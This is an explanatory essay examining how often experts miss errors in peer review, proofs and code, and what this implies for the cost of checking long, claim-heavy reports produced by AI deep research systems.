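# Why experts miss errors in complex subjects, and what it costs to check long answers from reasoning models

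## What is the argument, and what does checking an answer involve?

In most fields that depend on expert knowledge, specialists check one another's work. Referees read papers before publication, mathematicians go through each other's proofs, and programmers review code before it goes into use, but all of them miss errors. Since late 2024, they have also had to check the output of reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through many intermediate steps before they answer. Some of these systems search and read many sources by themselves, then write long cited reports called deep research reports. One such report can contain hundreds of claims, meaning checkable statements that are usually one sentence each.

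The worry about these answers takes the form of an argument:

1. As a subject grows more complex, specialists in it find a smaller share of the errors present (their detection rate falls).
2. Reasoning models produce answers with hundreds of claims, many of which depend on one another.
3. The time available for checking is limited.
4. Therefore errors remain in these answers that nobody has looked for, or that somebody looked for and did not find.

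The two halves of the conclusion rest on different premises. Of the stated premises, only 2 and 3 are needed to show that some errors remain because nobody looked for them, since even a checker who never missed an error would leave some behind if she ran out of time after 60 of 300 claims. Showing that other errors remain because somebody looked for them and missed them requires a detection rate below 100%, and premise 1 adds that this rate falls as the subject gets harder. Both halves also assume, without stating it, that the answers contain errors.

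Each premise can fail separately. Premise 1 compares simple and complex subjects, so a low detection rate alone does not establish it. If specialists missed a third of the errors in both, they would be poor checkers, but premise 1 would still be false. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reports that specialists judged only 60.8% of test claims correctly in AI-written reports from their own fields. That score is poor, but it covers only one level of difficulty, so it cannot show whether specialists miss more errors as subjects become more complex. Premise 2 fails for short answers, and it matters much less for a long answer if the reader's decision depends on only three or four claims. Premise 3 fails where a machine can do the checking cheaply, or where the stakes are high enough to justify paying for the hours.

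The unstated premise would fail if the models stopped making mistakes. In *The Deep Research problem* (February 2025), the technology analyst Benedict Evans argues that only this would help him. He still couldn't trust a table that improved from 85% right to 91% right. He writes that a system that was always right would change everything, but that nobody knows whether one is possible.

The parts of the argument come from different people. Huang and colleagues supply the count in premise 2 and a version of premise 1 about narrow expertise. Evans states premise 3 most bluntly, saying that if he has to check every number in a table, the table has saved him no time. Feng and Liu (2026), in *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching*, write about researchers who set the direction and leave most of the labour to AI agents. They list "verification asymmetry" among eight technical limitations of the practice,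 and they repeat a warning from older work on automation that people who trust a system too much accept its errors uncritically.

OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025), the launch announcement for the company's report-writing product, promises by contrast that clear citations make the information easy to verify. Evans partly agrees. He says that the system cuts the work on a 20-page report from days to hours for someone who knows the topic deeply, and that such a person can correct every error in it. Premise 1 gives a reason to doubt that even this person can correct every error.

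### Reasoning models and deep research reports

A reasoning model can go wrong in its answer or in its reasoning, and IEEE Spectrum's *AI's Wrong Answers Are Bad. Its Wrong Reasoning Is Worse* treats faulty reasoning as the more serious problem. The way these models are trained helps explain how they can reach correct answers through faulty reasoning. According to IEEE Spectrum, developers get a base model to write out chains of reasoning, then reward the chains that lead to the best final answers. They need to verify a response before rewarding it, so they have trained these models mainly on tasks where verification is easy. A chain with a bad step can still earn a reward if its final answer is correct.

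OpenAI built its deep research product on an early version of its o3 reasoning model. The user types a request, and the system searches and reads for 5 to 30 minutes, then produces a cited report that may draw on hundreds of online sources. According to OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), the company trained the model on browsing tasks. Some had a known correct answer, while others were more open-ended and had only a rubric (a list of criteria for grading). Another model graded the responses, so a good grade on the open-ended tasks, which most resemble report writing, meant that this model had rated the response as meeting the criteria.

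Such a system produces three texts that readers easily confuse: the chain of thought, which is the hidden working the model generates on its way to an answer; the displayed explanation; and the final answer, here the report. In OpenAI's product, the explanation appears in a sidebar, and OpenAI states that a separate model, a specially instructed o3-mini, writes it by summarising the chain of thought. The samples on OpenAI's launch page consist of short headings, such as "Tracking journal clues", each followed by a sentence or two about what the system is looking for. Someone who reads the sidebar closely is therefore reading one model's summary of another model's working, and the summary may omit a bad step. The Chinese developer DeepSeek instead lets users of its R1 model read the chain of thought itself.

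Premise 2 is about the length of the final answer. If it were about the hidden working, the argument would wrongly cover answers that take seconds to check, because long working can end in such an answer. If a model takes an hour to find the two prime factors of a large number, the reader only has to multiply them to check the result. With a proof, the reader has to follow the steps because they are the answer. A deep research report is more like a proof, because its value is in the claims it makes along the way, and no single operation at the end confirms them all.

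### What "complex" can mean

The word "complex" in Premise 1 covers at least three things. Huang and colleagues encountered all of them in a pilot study when they tried to verify AI-written research reports claim by claim.

One difficulty in checking a long answer is the number of steps. A single report in the pilot could contain hundreds of verifiable statements. If the statements are independent, checking them takes a long time but is easy to divide, so ten people can check thirty statements each.

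Another is dependence between steps. Some single claims in the pilot took hours to resolve because the evidence was scattered across technical sources and had to be pieced together. Within the answer, a wrong figure near the beginning also carries into everything the model derives from it. Every later step may be faultless in itself, so a checker who receives only those steps will find nothing wrong. Dividing the claims among ten people, thirty each, is therefore a weaker safeguard here.

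Material can also span several specialities, each of them narrow. Huang and colleagues asked a person with PhD-level knowledge of reinforcement learning for language models (training by reward) to verify a report on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before it answers. The person worked more slowly and made more errors, even though an outsider would place both topics in the same field. The same happened when an expert in retrieval-augmented generation checked a report on reinforcement learning. Expertise can also become outdated. An annotator who had moved from retrieval to another topic was less familiar with the recent literature.

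A long list of dates is complex only in its number of steps. In a ten-line proof, every line may depend on the one before. A one-page recommendation about a dam can need a hydrologist, an ecologist and a lawyer. Premise 1 might well be true for one of these and false for another. Evidence that long documents tire readers, for example, is not evidence about the ten-line proof.

### Three kinds of checking

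Checking a cited claim can involve up to three separate questions: whether the source says what the report attributes to it, whether the source is right, and whether the conclusion follows from what the sources establish. When OpenAI launched the product, it listed weaknesses in all three areas, saying that the system could invent facts, struggle to tell authoritative information from rumour, and draw incorrect inferences.

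FutureSearch's *OpenAI Deep Research* (2025) gives an example of each, drawn from six queries whose answers the testers already knew. When asked who first published a widely cited projection of the cost of cybercrime, the system found the original document, by CyberSecurity Ventures, but credited the figure to Statista, which republishes other people's data. For the size of the alternative meat market, it reported $7.2 billion from a poor source, although by its own account it had read the authoritative report, which gives $6.4 billion. For excess deaths in the United Kingdom during the pandemic, it extrapolated from outdated data to get 2,730 per million, while the full dataset gives 3,473. FutureSearch picked out these six failures as strange, so they illustrate types of error but don't show how common each type is.

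Citations mostly help readers check attribution, which is whether a source supports the sentence that cites it. Huang and colleagues object to the common practice of testing a report this way, because a source can support a claim while being outdated, disputed or cherry-picked. Automatic tools also check attribution only partially. According to *DEER* (2025), a benchmark for expert reports, existing citation checkers typically skip sentences without citations. *DEER* tries to fill this gap by letting those sentences inherit citations from earlier ones. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), which presents a method for tracing citation mistakes, evaluates only running text and leaves out the numbers in tables.

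It is harder to tell from the surface of the prose whether a conclusion follows. *DREAM* (2026) describes an experiment with pairs of reports. One report in each pair was well reasoned, and the researchers inserted circular arguments or unsupported claims into the other but kept the writing fluent. An existing automatic scoring method gave the flawed versions marks about 9% lower on average, and it often scored a flawed report above the sound one. A method that the researchers had designed to probe the reasoning gave the flawed versions marks about 40% lower. The researchers were testing their own method, and they planted the flaws, which may differ from the ones that models make unprompted. But the experiment does show that a grader can read a whole report and respond mainly to how well it reads.

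None of the three jobs is obviously safe to skip. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) sorted the agents' failures by stage and found 28% in reasoning, 33% in retrieval and 39% in writing. The writing failures include technical terms, methods and references that look professional but have no factual support, as well as wordiness, which is a different kind of fault.

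All three jobs start from a claim on the page, so none of them reveals what the report left out. FutureSearch asked for a table of one software company's products and received 34 of a possible 45, with no sign that any were missing. A specialist is more likely to notice an omission. In *Adventures with Deep Research*, the economist John Q (2025) describes asking for the literature on housework and noticing at once that a classic was missing, Ruth Schwartz Cowan's *More Work for Mother*. But the same search also found a recent book he hadn't heard of, by an author he knew. If the system had missed that book too, he would have had no way to notice.

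### One figure for the Japanese smartphone market

Evans's essay contains the clearest worked example of these checks. He examined a sample report that OpenAI had put on its product page in February 2025. OpenAI has since changed the underlying model, and in February 2026 it let users restrict searches to sites they trust. The example is still useful because it shows the work involved in checking a number, which does not depend on how often today's systems get such numbers wrong.

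The request OpenAI printed with its sample was for four figures on each of ten developed and ten developing countries, eighty in total: the share of phones running iOS (Apple's system), the share running Android (Google's), the percentage of people who want to learn another language, and the change in mobile penetration over ten years. It also included a question about which markets to target with a new iOS translation app. Evans looked at one country, Japan, where the table had 69% iOS and 31% Android.

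Evans first checked the named sources, Statcounter and Statista. He already knew that Statcounter, which measures web traffic, overstates the iPhone's share of phones in use, because people with iPhones use their phones more. Its figure for Japan was not 69%, and had not been for over a year. Statista took longer to check because visitors are asked to register or pay. He found that the actual source was the research firm Kantar Worldpanel, whose figures were 63% Android and 36% iOS, close to the reverse of those in the table.

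This showed that neither source supported the number, but not whether the number was correct, because Kantar's figures moved by as much as 20 percentage points from one month to the next, and the mix of phones in use doesn't change that fast. Evans then turned to a survey by a Japanese regulator, which put phones in use at about 53% Android and 47% iOS. But "adoption" could also mean phones sold, share of traffic or share of spending on apps, and someone has to decide which meaning applies before any of the numbers can be judged right.

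Checking one cell of the table involved deciding what the question meant, judging each source, doing two look-ups, tracing a figure back to its original publisher and searching for independent data. Evans did not check the recommendations. They would have needed a separate check, because a developer choosing markets for an iPhone app might rank Japan differently at 47% than at 69%, and the ranking also depends on the other nineteen countries.

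His expertise helped a good deal with some of this work, but not all of it. He knew immediately that Statcounter was the wrong tool, which a newcomer probably would not have known. But to find out that Statcounter's figure for Japan was not 69%, he had to open the page and look, as anybody else would have. He would have had to do the same for each of the seventy-odd other figures in the table.

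## How often do specialists miss errors in their own field?

Evans found one wrong figure in his table, but his detection rate is unknown because nobody knows how many others it contained. Researchers at medical journals avoided this problem by planting errors in a paper, sending it to referees, and counting how many of the planted errors the referees mentioned in their reports.

### Planted errors in medical papers

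Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998), in *Effect on the quality of peer-review of blinding reviewers*, took a paper that a general medical journal had already accepted and added eight weaknesses. They sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers, and 221 returned a report. On average, the reports commented on two of the eight weaknesses. Reviewers did no better when the authors' names were hidden or when they had to sign their reports. One group did not know it was in an experiment. The researchers pooled its results with those of a group that did know, and the pooled average of 1.9 weaknesses was in line with the other groups.

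In the same year, Baxt and colleagues reported sending 262 reviewers for the *Annals of Emergency Medicine* a manuscript with 10 major and 13 minor planted errors. The reviewers missed two-thirds of the major errors, and about 7% recommended accepting the paper.

The largest of these experiments involved 607 reviewers for the BMJ. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, sent them three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors of method. On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, a detection rate of 29% to 33%. According to an earlier report on the same experiment, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, the papers were published accounts of randomised controlled trials, which assign participants to groups by chance.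 The researchers chose papers on medical records and communication because these topics matter in every branch of medicine, so few reviewers would lack the knowledge to judge them.

Journals usually ask more than one reviewer. If three reviewers each had an independent 30% chance of finding any given error, together they would find about 66% of the errors (1 − 0.7³). The real figure is probably lower, because reviewers tend to notice the same things. In all three BMJ papers, the error reviewers found most often was biased randomisation, a flaw in how the trial assigned people to groups. Over 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection spotted it. Reviewers were worst at finding errors about the study's context, and a third reviewer with the same habits adds little there.

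These counts understate what some reviewers noticed, because a reviewer who has found two fatal flaws may see no point in listing seven more. Trisha Greenhalgh says in a letter to *Times Higher Education* that when she received such a paper, she wrote a quick paragraph recommending rejection and went back to her job. Nobody asked her for a fuller list. Schroter and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their 2004 paper.

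But early stopping can only explain the reports of reviewers who rejected the paper. Someone who recommends publication after revision has good reason to list what needs revising, but Schroter and colleagues found that reviewers who did not recommend rejection reported fewer errors, and fewer than 40% of them mentioned the biased randomisation. In the group that received no training, 24% did not recommend rejecting the second paper, which had nine major errors.

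The reviewers in the trial knew that it was a test and were unpaid, which may have made them careless or unusually careful. Some worked out that the papers were altered versions of published ones and looked harder for errors. Those who dropped out after the first paper had found an average of 2.11 major errors in it, compared with 2.67 for those who continued, so the figures for the later papers come from slightly better reviewers.

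### Can reviewers learn to find more?

The BMJ trial mainly tested training. One group attended a full-day workshop, another received a self-teaching package, and a control group got nothing. Two to three months later, on the second paper, Schroter and colleagues found that the self-taught reviewers reported 3.14 major errors on average, the workshop group 2.96 and the controls 2.13. The trained reviewers therefore caught about one more error out of nine. On the third paper, some six months after that, the trained groups were still slightly ahead (3.37 and 3.18, against 2.71), but the difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for where each group began. The reviewers had been more optimistic, with 81% of those asked after the workshop expecting their reviews to improve.

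*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a 2016 meta-analysis, pools the BMJ trial with three from the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, covering 616 reviewers in all, and finds that training had no effect on the quality of their reports. Results varied considerably between trials and the margin of error was wide, so a modest benefit remains possible. In one of the *Annals* trials, *Does mentoring new peer reviewers improve review quality?*, Houry, Green and Callaham (2012) randomly assigned new reviewers over four years to receive either the journal's standard written materials or those materials plus a senior reviewer, with whom they discussed each of their first three reviews. The mentored reviewers did no better. Both results concern the quality of the reviews, which is a looser measure than a count of planted errors.

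Reviewers may still be able to learn the skill through longer training. Schroter and colleagues cite earlier observational research in which reviewers with extended training in epidemiology and statistics wrote better reviews. This evidence is weaker than a trial because people who choose to study statistics for years may also differ from others in other ways. But it is consistent with the other evidence that a day's instruction is not enough to make a doctor a methodologist.

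The time spent reviewing may also matter. According to the meta-analysis, trained BMJ reviewers spent about 117 minutes on a paper and untrained reviewers about 109. The trial did not test what they would have found in ten minutes.

### Errors that nobody planted

Planted errors may be more or less obvious than the ones authors make by accident. One study avoided this problem by using a published report of a clinical trial that already contained 39 discrepancies (pairs of statements or results that could not both be true). The NHS's *Effect of revealing authors conflicts of interests in peer review* reports that 260 readers missed 95% of them, which means each reader found about two. In principle, these should have been among the easier errors to establish, since confirming a contradiction within a paper only requires comparing one passage with another.

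A preliminary study presented at the Peer Review Congress had more favorable results for reviewers. It followed 12 articles through the BMJ's real review process, with 45 reviewers and 21 rounds of review, and scored how well the process dealt with two types of error. It found that the process worked well on errors in the research itself and much less well on errors in the mental model underlying the research. These scores are not detection rates, because nobody has a full list of the errors in real articles, and the sample is small. The weakness resembles the one in the planted-error trial, where reviewers were worst at errors of context.

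Reviewers can also miss more errors when they welcome a paper's result. Emerson and colleagues wrote two versions of a fabricated manuscript, identical except that one reported a positive result and the other no effect. The errors were equally difficult in both versions, but reviewers found more of them in the one with no effect. They also rated the positive version's methods section higher, although the two methods sections were the same word for word.

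Most of this evidence comes from medicine, and the main experiments are over twenty years old. In the January 2026 revision of his survey of randomised experiments on peer review, Kevin Boudreau still describes causal research on the subject as limited.

### Mathematicians and short proofs

Errors ought to be easier to catch in mathematics, because a proof contains the evidence needed to check it, and a wrong step is wrong whatever the reader thinks of the result. In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, Inglis and Alcock (2012) asked 12 research mathematicians and 18 first-year undergraduates to judge whether each of six short proofs was valid. Three of the proofs contained clear mistakes, and every mathematician rejected all three. The undergraduates accepted a flawed proof in 28 of 54 judgments, which is about chance, and their total reading time did not differ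 significantly from the mathematicians'.

One of the flawed proofs the mathematicians had to catch tries to show that infinitely many primes leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 (5, 13 and 17 are examples). It relies on the claim that any number leaving remainder 1 must be divisible by a prime that also leaves remainder 1. The number 21 is a counterexample, because it leaves remainder 1 but its prime factors, 3 and 7, both leave remainder 3. The theorem is true, so a reader who checks only the conclusion will not find the error.

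On the other three proofs the mathematicians split 7–5, 5–7 and 6–6. It would probably be a mistake to count these splits as missed errors. The 6–6 proof derives the integral of 1/x from the rule for integrating other powers of x, by letting the power approach −1. One mathematician objected that the author had not said how he was defining *e* and the logarithm, but added that she would bet the argument works. Inglis and Alcock suggest that either some readers spotted a problem that others overlooked, or they all noticed much the same things in the proof but held it to different standards.

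If mathematicians disagree about a proof because some of them overlooked a problem, those who missed it should change their minds when someone points it out. Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, asked 109 research mathematicians to judge a single calculus proof and again found substantial disagreement. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the proof, and those who had accepted it rarely changed their minds. This suggests that the disagreement came more from different standards than from missed errors.

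Weber (2008), in *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, had already recorded the same kind of disagreement. He watched eight mathematicians think aloud as they checked eight arguments in number theory. One was a five-line student proof that if *n*² is divisible by 3, then so is *n*. The student goes straight from "*n* times *n* is a multiple of 3" to "*n* is a multiple of 3". The step is correct, because a prime that divides a product must divide one of the factors, but the student does not say so. Five of the eight called the proof invalid, two called it valid, and one would not decide. All eight had seen the gap and knew how to fill it, but they could not tell whether a student on that course was entitled to leave it.

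In *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, Weber and Czocher (2019) showed five arguments to 94 mathematicians. The mathematicians largely agreed about the typical proofs but disagreed about one argument that relied on a picture and one that relied on a computer, both of which they considered untypical.

Weber's recordings give some reason to doubt that mathematicians check a page or less as reliably as the evidence so far suggests. His participants came to 225 steps that they could reasonably have questioned, and accepted 122 of them immediately, without comment. They rejected 20 and could not decide on 6. They hesitated over the other 77 before convincing themselves to accept them. They constructed a proof, or something close to one, for only 15 of those 77, and relied on examples for 19. One participant, checking a claim about 3 raised to any even power, tried the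 power 2, saw that it worked and moved on. The claim was true, but he would also have accepted a false claim that held for the power 2.

Who wrote a proof also matters. Four of the eight mathematicians Weber studied said they were more willing to assume a doubtful step was wrong if a student had written it than if a mathematician had. One said he does not usually read the proofs in research papers if he is already convinced of the result, and that he would probably believe a published proof in an unfamiliar field. In the experiments he judged validity as he had been asked to, so a rate measured under those conditions is likely to overstate how many errors specialists catch in everyday reading.

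### Programmers reading code

Software engineers have an advantage over referees because they can run code after reading it, and testing then reveals some of the errors they missed. In *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, Kemerer and Paulk (2009) used defect records from two sets of programs, one of 371 and one of 246. The programmers were following the Personal Software Process, in which they review their own work and log each defect and the time they spent. When they reviewed 200 lines an hour or fewer, they found more than half of the defects in their code and nearly two-thirds of those in their designs. Review speed still made a significant difference after Kemerer and Paulk accounted for programmer ability.

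These rates are higher than those in peer review, but the two are hard to compare because the programmers were reading their own work. The records also omit defects that nobody ever discovered, so the true detection rate must be somewhat lower. The study does establish that the same sort of person finds fewer defects when reading faster, which matters for anyone who has to check a longer document in the same amount of time.

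*Characteristics of Useful Code Reviews* (Bosu, Greiler and Bird, 2015) analysed about 1.5 million review comments from five Microsoft projects. The more files a change touched, the smaller the share of comments that were useful to its author. Reviewers of a large change might in principle still have made more useful comments in total, among more useless ones. The study measured how useful comments were and had no list of the errors present.

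### Answer keys that experts had approved

AI developers test their models on questions that experts write and other experts review, but many errors have survived that review. In June 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath, its collection of very hard mathematics problems. The correction addressed errors in 42% of the problems. That figure is the share of problems that still had errors after review. Calculating the share of errors that the original reviewers missed would also require a count of the errors they caught.

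In February 2026, OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks with automatic tests. The auditors picked out 138 tasks that models often failed, 27.6% of the set, and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 tasks, or at least 16% of the whole set. The higher percentage reflects the choice of sample. Tasks that models often fail are a sensible place to look for faulty tests, because a faulty test can make a correct solution look like a failure.

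A reviewer could easily approve a test like that, because it agrees with the one known solution when the two are read side by side. The fault appears only when somebody writes a different correct solution, and reviewers had little reason to write one for every task.

In 2025, FutureHouse, a non-profit research laboratory, reported that published research directly contradicted the official answers to about 29% of the chemistry and biology questions it examined in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions across many subjects. It had run an AI literature-search system over the questions and then asked human experts to check a sample of the results. FutureHouse noted that the exam's reviewers did not have to verify the full reasoning behind an answer if that would take more than five minutes. The organisers had also kept only questions that the leading models of the time got wrong, which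 selects for questions with wrong official answers as much as for difficult questions.

These audits show that errors survive expert review in difficult subjects. They are weaker evidence of what an expert can find, because in at least one case the experts weren't asked to spend long looking.

### Low detection and falling detection

Reviewers in the peer-review experiments detected few errors, but the experiments do not test premise 1, that detection rates fall as a subject grows more complex. None compared easy papers with hard ones. Detection rates were nearly the same for the three BMJ papers, which nobody had graded by difficulty.

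Comparing the mathematicians with the medical reviewers doesn't isolate the effect of complexity, because the two groups had different tasks. The mathematicians caught every clear mistake in a proof of a few lines, while the reviewers caught 30% of the major errors in a full paper, which is more complex. But a mathematician needed to find only one fatal mistake to reach the right verdict, whereas a reviewer's score depended on listing nine. The reviewers do much better when judged by their verdicts, since 76% of the untrained group rejected the second paper. That reduces the gap from 70 percentage points to 24, and differences in time, motivation and subject could account for some of what remains.

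The undergraduates in Inglis and Alcock's study read the same flawed proofs as the mathematicians and rejected only 48% of them. If "difficult" means difficult for the person reading, detection fell steeply with difficulty. This supports a version of premise 1 about people working beyond their competence. It does not show that specialists get worse within their own field as the material gets harder, because the study included no proofs that the mathematicians would have found hard. Even the longest was far less demanding than Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which its referees could not fully certify after years of work.

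A direct test would plant the same kind of error in easy and hard material and give both to the same specialists. A 2024 study in *Nature* varied difficulty, but its participants checked answers from language models. Among the studies of human work, Weber's comes closest, because his eight mathematicians read student proofs and more advanced ones in a single session. Four of the mathematicians accepted an advanced proof that had appeared in the *American Mathematical Monthly*. The other four could not establish whether one of its steps was justified. Three of them declined to give a verdict, and the fourth said the proof was "probably valid" and that he would need more time. The harder material clearly made it harder for them to decide, but the proof was valid, so it contained no error to miss.

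## Why does complexity hide errors from people who know the subject?

The mathematicians who could not decide about the *Monthly* proof knew where they were stuck, but an error is more dangerous when a specialist reads past it without noticing. Psychologists have studied several ways this happens, but mostly with scans, photographs and short texts, so their findings may not apply to an argument with a hundred steps.

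### Parts that no single reader can judge

When an answer crosses specialities, each reader checks the parts she knows and takes the rest on trust, so an error in the rest can get through even if she checks her own part well. She may also be competent in less of her own field than her job title suggests. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman and Klein use the term "fractionated expertise" for professionals who are skilled at some of their tasks and not at others, and they think most expertise is like this. An auditor who is good at checking what customers owe a company, for example, may be much worse at spotting signs of fraud.

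They add that professionals and the people watching them both have trouble telling where real skill ends. Some professionals, such as weather forecasters and structural engineers, handle this well and tend to know who understands a problem better than they do. But a reader who doesn't realise she is outside her area of expertise has no reason to ask someone who knows more.

These examples come from a review and don't measure how many errors get through. In the pilot by Huang and colleagues, people checked reports from a neighbouring speciality more slowly and less accurately. That evidence is more direct, but it comes from only a few people. Giving each part of an answer to the right specialist could still miss errors in how the parts fit together.

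### Sound steps that conflict

Suppose a report recommends that a town build a reservoir, and argues as follows:

1. Each resident uses 200 litres of water a day.
2. The town has 50,000 residents, so it uses 10 million litres a day.
3. The reservoir would hold 1,200 million litres, which is enough for 120 days.
4. The longest drought on record lasted 100 days, so the reservoir would secure the town's supply.
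5. Planners expect the town to grow to 80,000 residents.
6. Water bills from 80,000 residents would repay the loan, so the town can afford the reservoir.

A hydrologist could approve steps 1 to 4 and an economist steps 5 and 6 without either missing an error in their own part. But the supply calculation uses a population of 50,000 and the financial one uses 80,000. A population of 80,000 would use 16 million litres of water a day and empty the reservoir in 75 days, before the end of a 100-day drought.

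To be sure of finding a conflict like this, a reader would have to compare every step with every other. Each of *n* steps can be paired with *n* − 1 others, which counts every pair twice, so there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. The six steps above have 15 pairs. An argument with 100 steps has 4,950, and one with 200 has 19,900, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the number of comparisons.

Dividing the work makes this worse. If ten specialists take ten steps each, each can compare the 45 pairs of steps within her own share. Together they cover 450 pairs. The other 4,500, about 91% of the total, pair steps from two different specialists.

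Most pairs of steps are unrelated, and a careful reader could list every population figure in the report and check whether they agree. But she would first have to realise that population is the assumption to follow, and nothing in step 2 shows that the supply calculation depends on the town staying the same size. Comparing pairs can also miss conflicts that involve three steps, and a hundred steps contain 161,700 groups of three. For example, a report might contain the claims, in different places, that plan A is cheaper than plan B, B is cheaper than C, and C is cheaper than A. Any two of these claims could be true together, but not all three.

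The best evidence that readers miss such conflicts is that 260 readers missed 95% of the 39 discrepancies in the published trial report. *Proofreading in Young and Older Adults* (Shafto, 2015) also cites earlier work in which older readers were as good as young ones at noticing violations of general knowledge, but worse at noticing that a text contradicted itself, especially when the conflicting passages were not next to each other. This hints that finding a distant contradiction requires some ability that isn't needed to find a false fact.

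### How much a reader can keep in mind

One possible reason is that people can hold and use only a small amount of information at once in working memory. By step 6 of the reservoir report, a reader probably remembers that the water supply is secure but has forgotten how many people it is secure for. Kahneman and Klein also point out that monitoring your own thinking takes effort and that other demanding work interferes with it. Following a difficult argument may therefore use up some of the attention a reader needs to question it.

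Shafto tested how well readers catch different types of error. She gave 48 people, half aged 18 to 24 and half aged 64 to 79, passages of about 350 words with 24 planted errors each, and allowed them seven minutes per passage. When nothing marked the errors, readers found and corrected 76% of the spelling mistakes, 63% of the grammatical ones and 39% of the errors of meaning. A reader can spot a misspelling by looking at one word, but she has to understand the sentence, and perhaps the ones around it, to notice that an author has swapped "smokers" and "nonsmokers".

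Half the passages were simple narratives and half came from advanced psychology texts, so the experiment resembles the test needed for premise 1, although the readers were not specialists. Overall, passage difficulty made no significant difference, but older readers did clearly worse than young ones on the hard passages and only slightly worse on the easy ones. The type of error mattered much more than passage difficulty. These results fit a version of premise 1 in which complex subjects hide errors because more of the errors depend on several parts of the text, not because the prose is harder to read.

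The older group missed more errors of grammar and meaning than the younger group, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how many digits they could repeat backwards, a common test of working memory. The result doesn't establish that working memory is the cause. A difference in attention could explain it equally well.

### Reading what ought to be there

People also miss errors they have the knowledge to correct. Readers of Shafto's passages corrected 83% of the errors when bold italics marked them, compared with 59% when they had to find the errors themselves. One passage about a mountain said that masses of ice slide downhill because of snow that is "never building up". The word should be "always", but a reader who understands how glaciers work can easily take in the intended meaning without noticing the word "never".

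If this is what happens, specialists should be especially likely to miss errors, because they know best what the author must have meant. But the evidence on familiarity is mixed. *Lexical Stress and Linguistic Predictability Influence Proofreading Behavior* describes experiments in which people proofread a passage faster and more accurately if they had read it before, and another in which familiarity made them miss more errors. These experiments tested the effect of knowing a particular text, which isn't the same as knowing a subject.

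Specialists can also fill a gap deliberately. Weber's eight mathematicians all saw the gap in the student's five-line proof, but they had been asked to judge the proof. Someone reading page 40 of a report may supply a missing step without noticing.

### Errors that are rare or unexpected

Most sentences in a reasonably good answer are correct, so a checker rarely finds an error. People who screen luggage or mammograms also rarely find what they are looking for. *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reports that people looking for tools among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs missed many more of them when tools were rare. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in 10% or fewer of the images. The Association for Psychological Science's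 *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game in which players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

Professional training does not remove the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, published in 2026, cites evidence of it in radiologists, airport screeners and drivers watching for hazards.

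Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. According to *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026), people typically report fewer targets of any kind when targets are rare, including fewer false alarms, which suggests that they want stronger evidence before saying yes and give up sooner when they see nothing. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) attributes many of the misses to hasty responses, and finds that people catch these errors when they can correct their responses. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most misses to wandering attention, based on an experiment with 60 people.

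The disagreement matters for anyone who checks text, because a reader can usually reread it. If haste is the main problem, a second reading should catch many of the missed errors, but if the reader's mind wandered the first time, it may wander again.

There are other reasons to be careful about applying these results to reading. A person looking for a knife in a suitcase knows roughly what a knife looks like, but a false sentence can look just like a true one. Rarity can also make an error stand out. *Not all grammar errors are equally noticed*, a study of naturally occurring errors in Danish, found that readers more often noticed the types that are rarer in students' writing, possibly because they had seen fewer of them. But those types also differ in other ways, such as whether the wrong form sounds like the right one, and the rarity of an error type in the language is different from the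 rarity of errors in a document.

If the effect does carry over, the planted-error experiments may even overstate how well peer reviewers find errors. The BMJ papers contained 14 errors each. Reviewers might find a smaller share of the errors in a paper with only two, because they would have less reason to keep looking.

There is better evidence that readers miss what they are not looking for, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. In the best-known medical demonstration, Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) inserted a picture of a gorilla into lung scans that radiologists were searching for signs of disease. Nearly 83% of the radiologists did not see the gorilla. Kates, Perche and colleagues (2021), in *Don't blink*, gave 90 physicians four written radiology reports and 12 minutes to describe any abnormalities. They had inserted an irrelevant sentence between two sentences about bones in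 one of the reports. For 44 of the physicians it was a line from the television series *Doctor Who*, and 33 of them (75%) noticed it. For the other 46 it was a normal finding from an eye examination, that the pupils were "equal, round, and reactive to light", which doesn't belong in a report on a scan. Only 10 of them (22%) noticed it.

Both sentences were equally out of place, but the physicians were much more likely to overlook the one that sounded like something a doctor would write. Senior physicians noticed the inserted sentences somewhat more often than trainees, but the difference was not statistically significant. Some physicians may have noticed the sentence and not mentioned it, since nobody asked about it directly, and the sentence was misplaced, not false. Still, everyone on the research team who was told to look for inserted text found it easily.

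Robson and Tangen (2023), in *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, hid an image of a gorilla in a fingerprint and found that professional analysts were more likely than novices to miss it when it was large. They interpret this as a sign of skill, because the analysts were ignoring something irrelevant to their task. But what counts as irrelevant depends on what a person is checking for. Someone checking whether each citation supports its sentence has good reason to ignore whether the sentences together support the conclusion, and she may miss a bad inference for the same reason that the analysts missed the gorilla.

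### Skill without feedback

Checkers could learn to overcome some of these problems, but only if they find out what they have missed. Kahneman and Klein argue that intuition becomes trustworthy only when the environment is regular enough to contain reliable cues and the person has had long practice with rapid, clear feedback. Chess players meet both conditions, but stock pickers lack reliable cues because any public information that predicted a share's price would already have changed the price.

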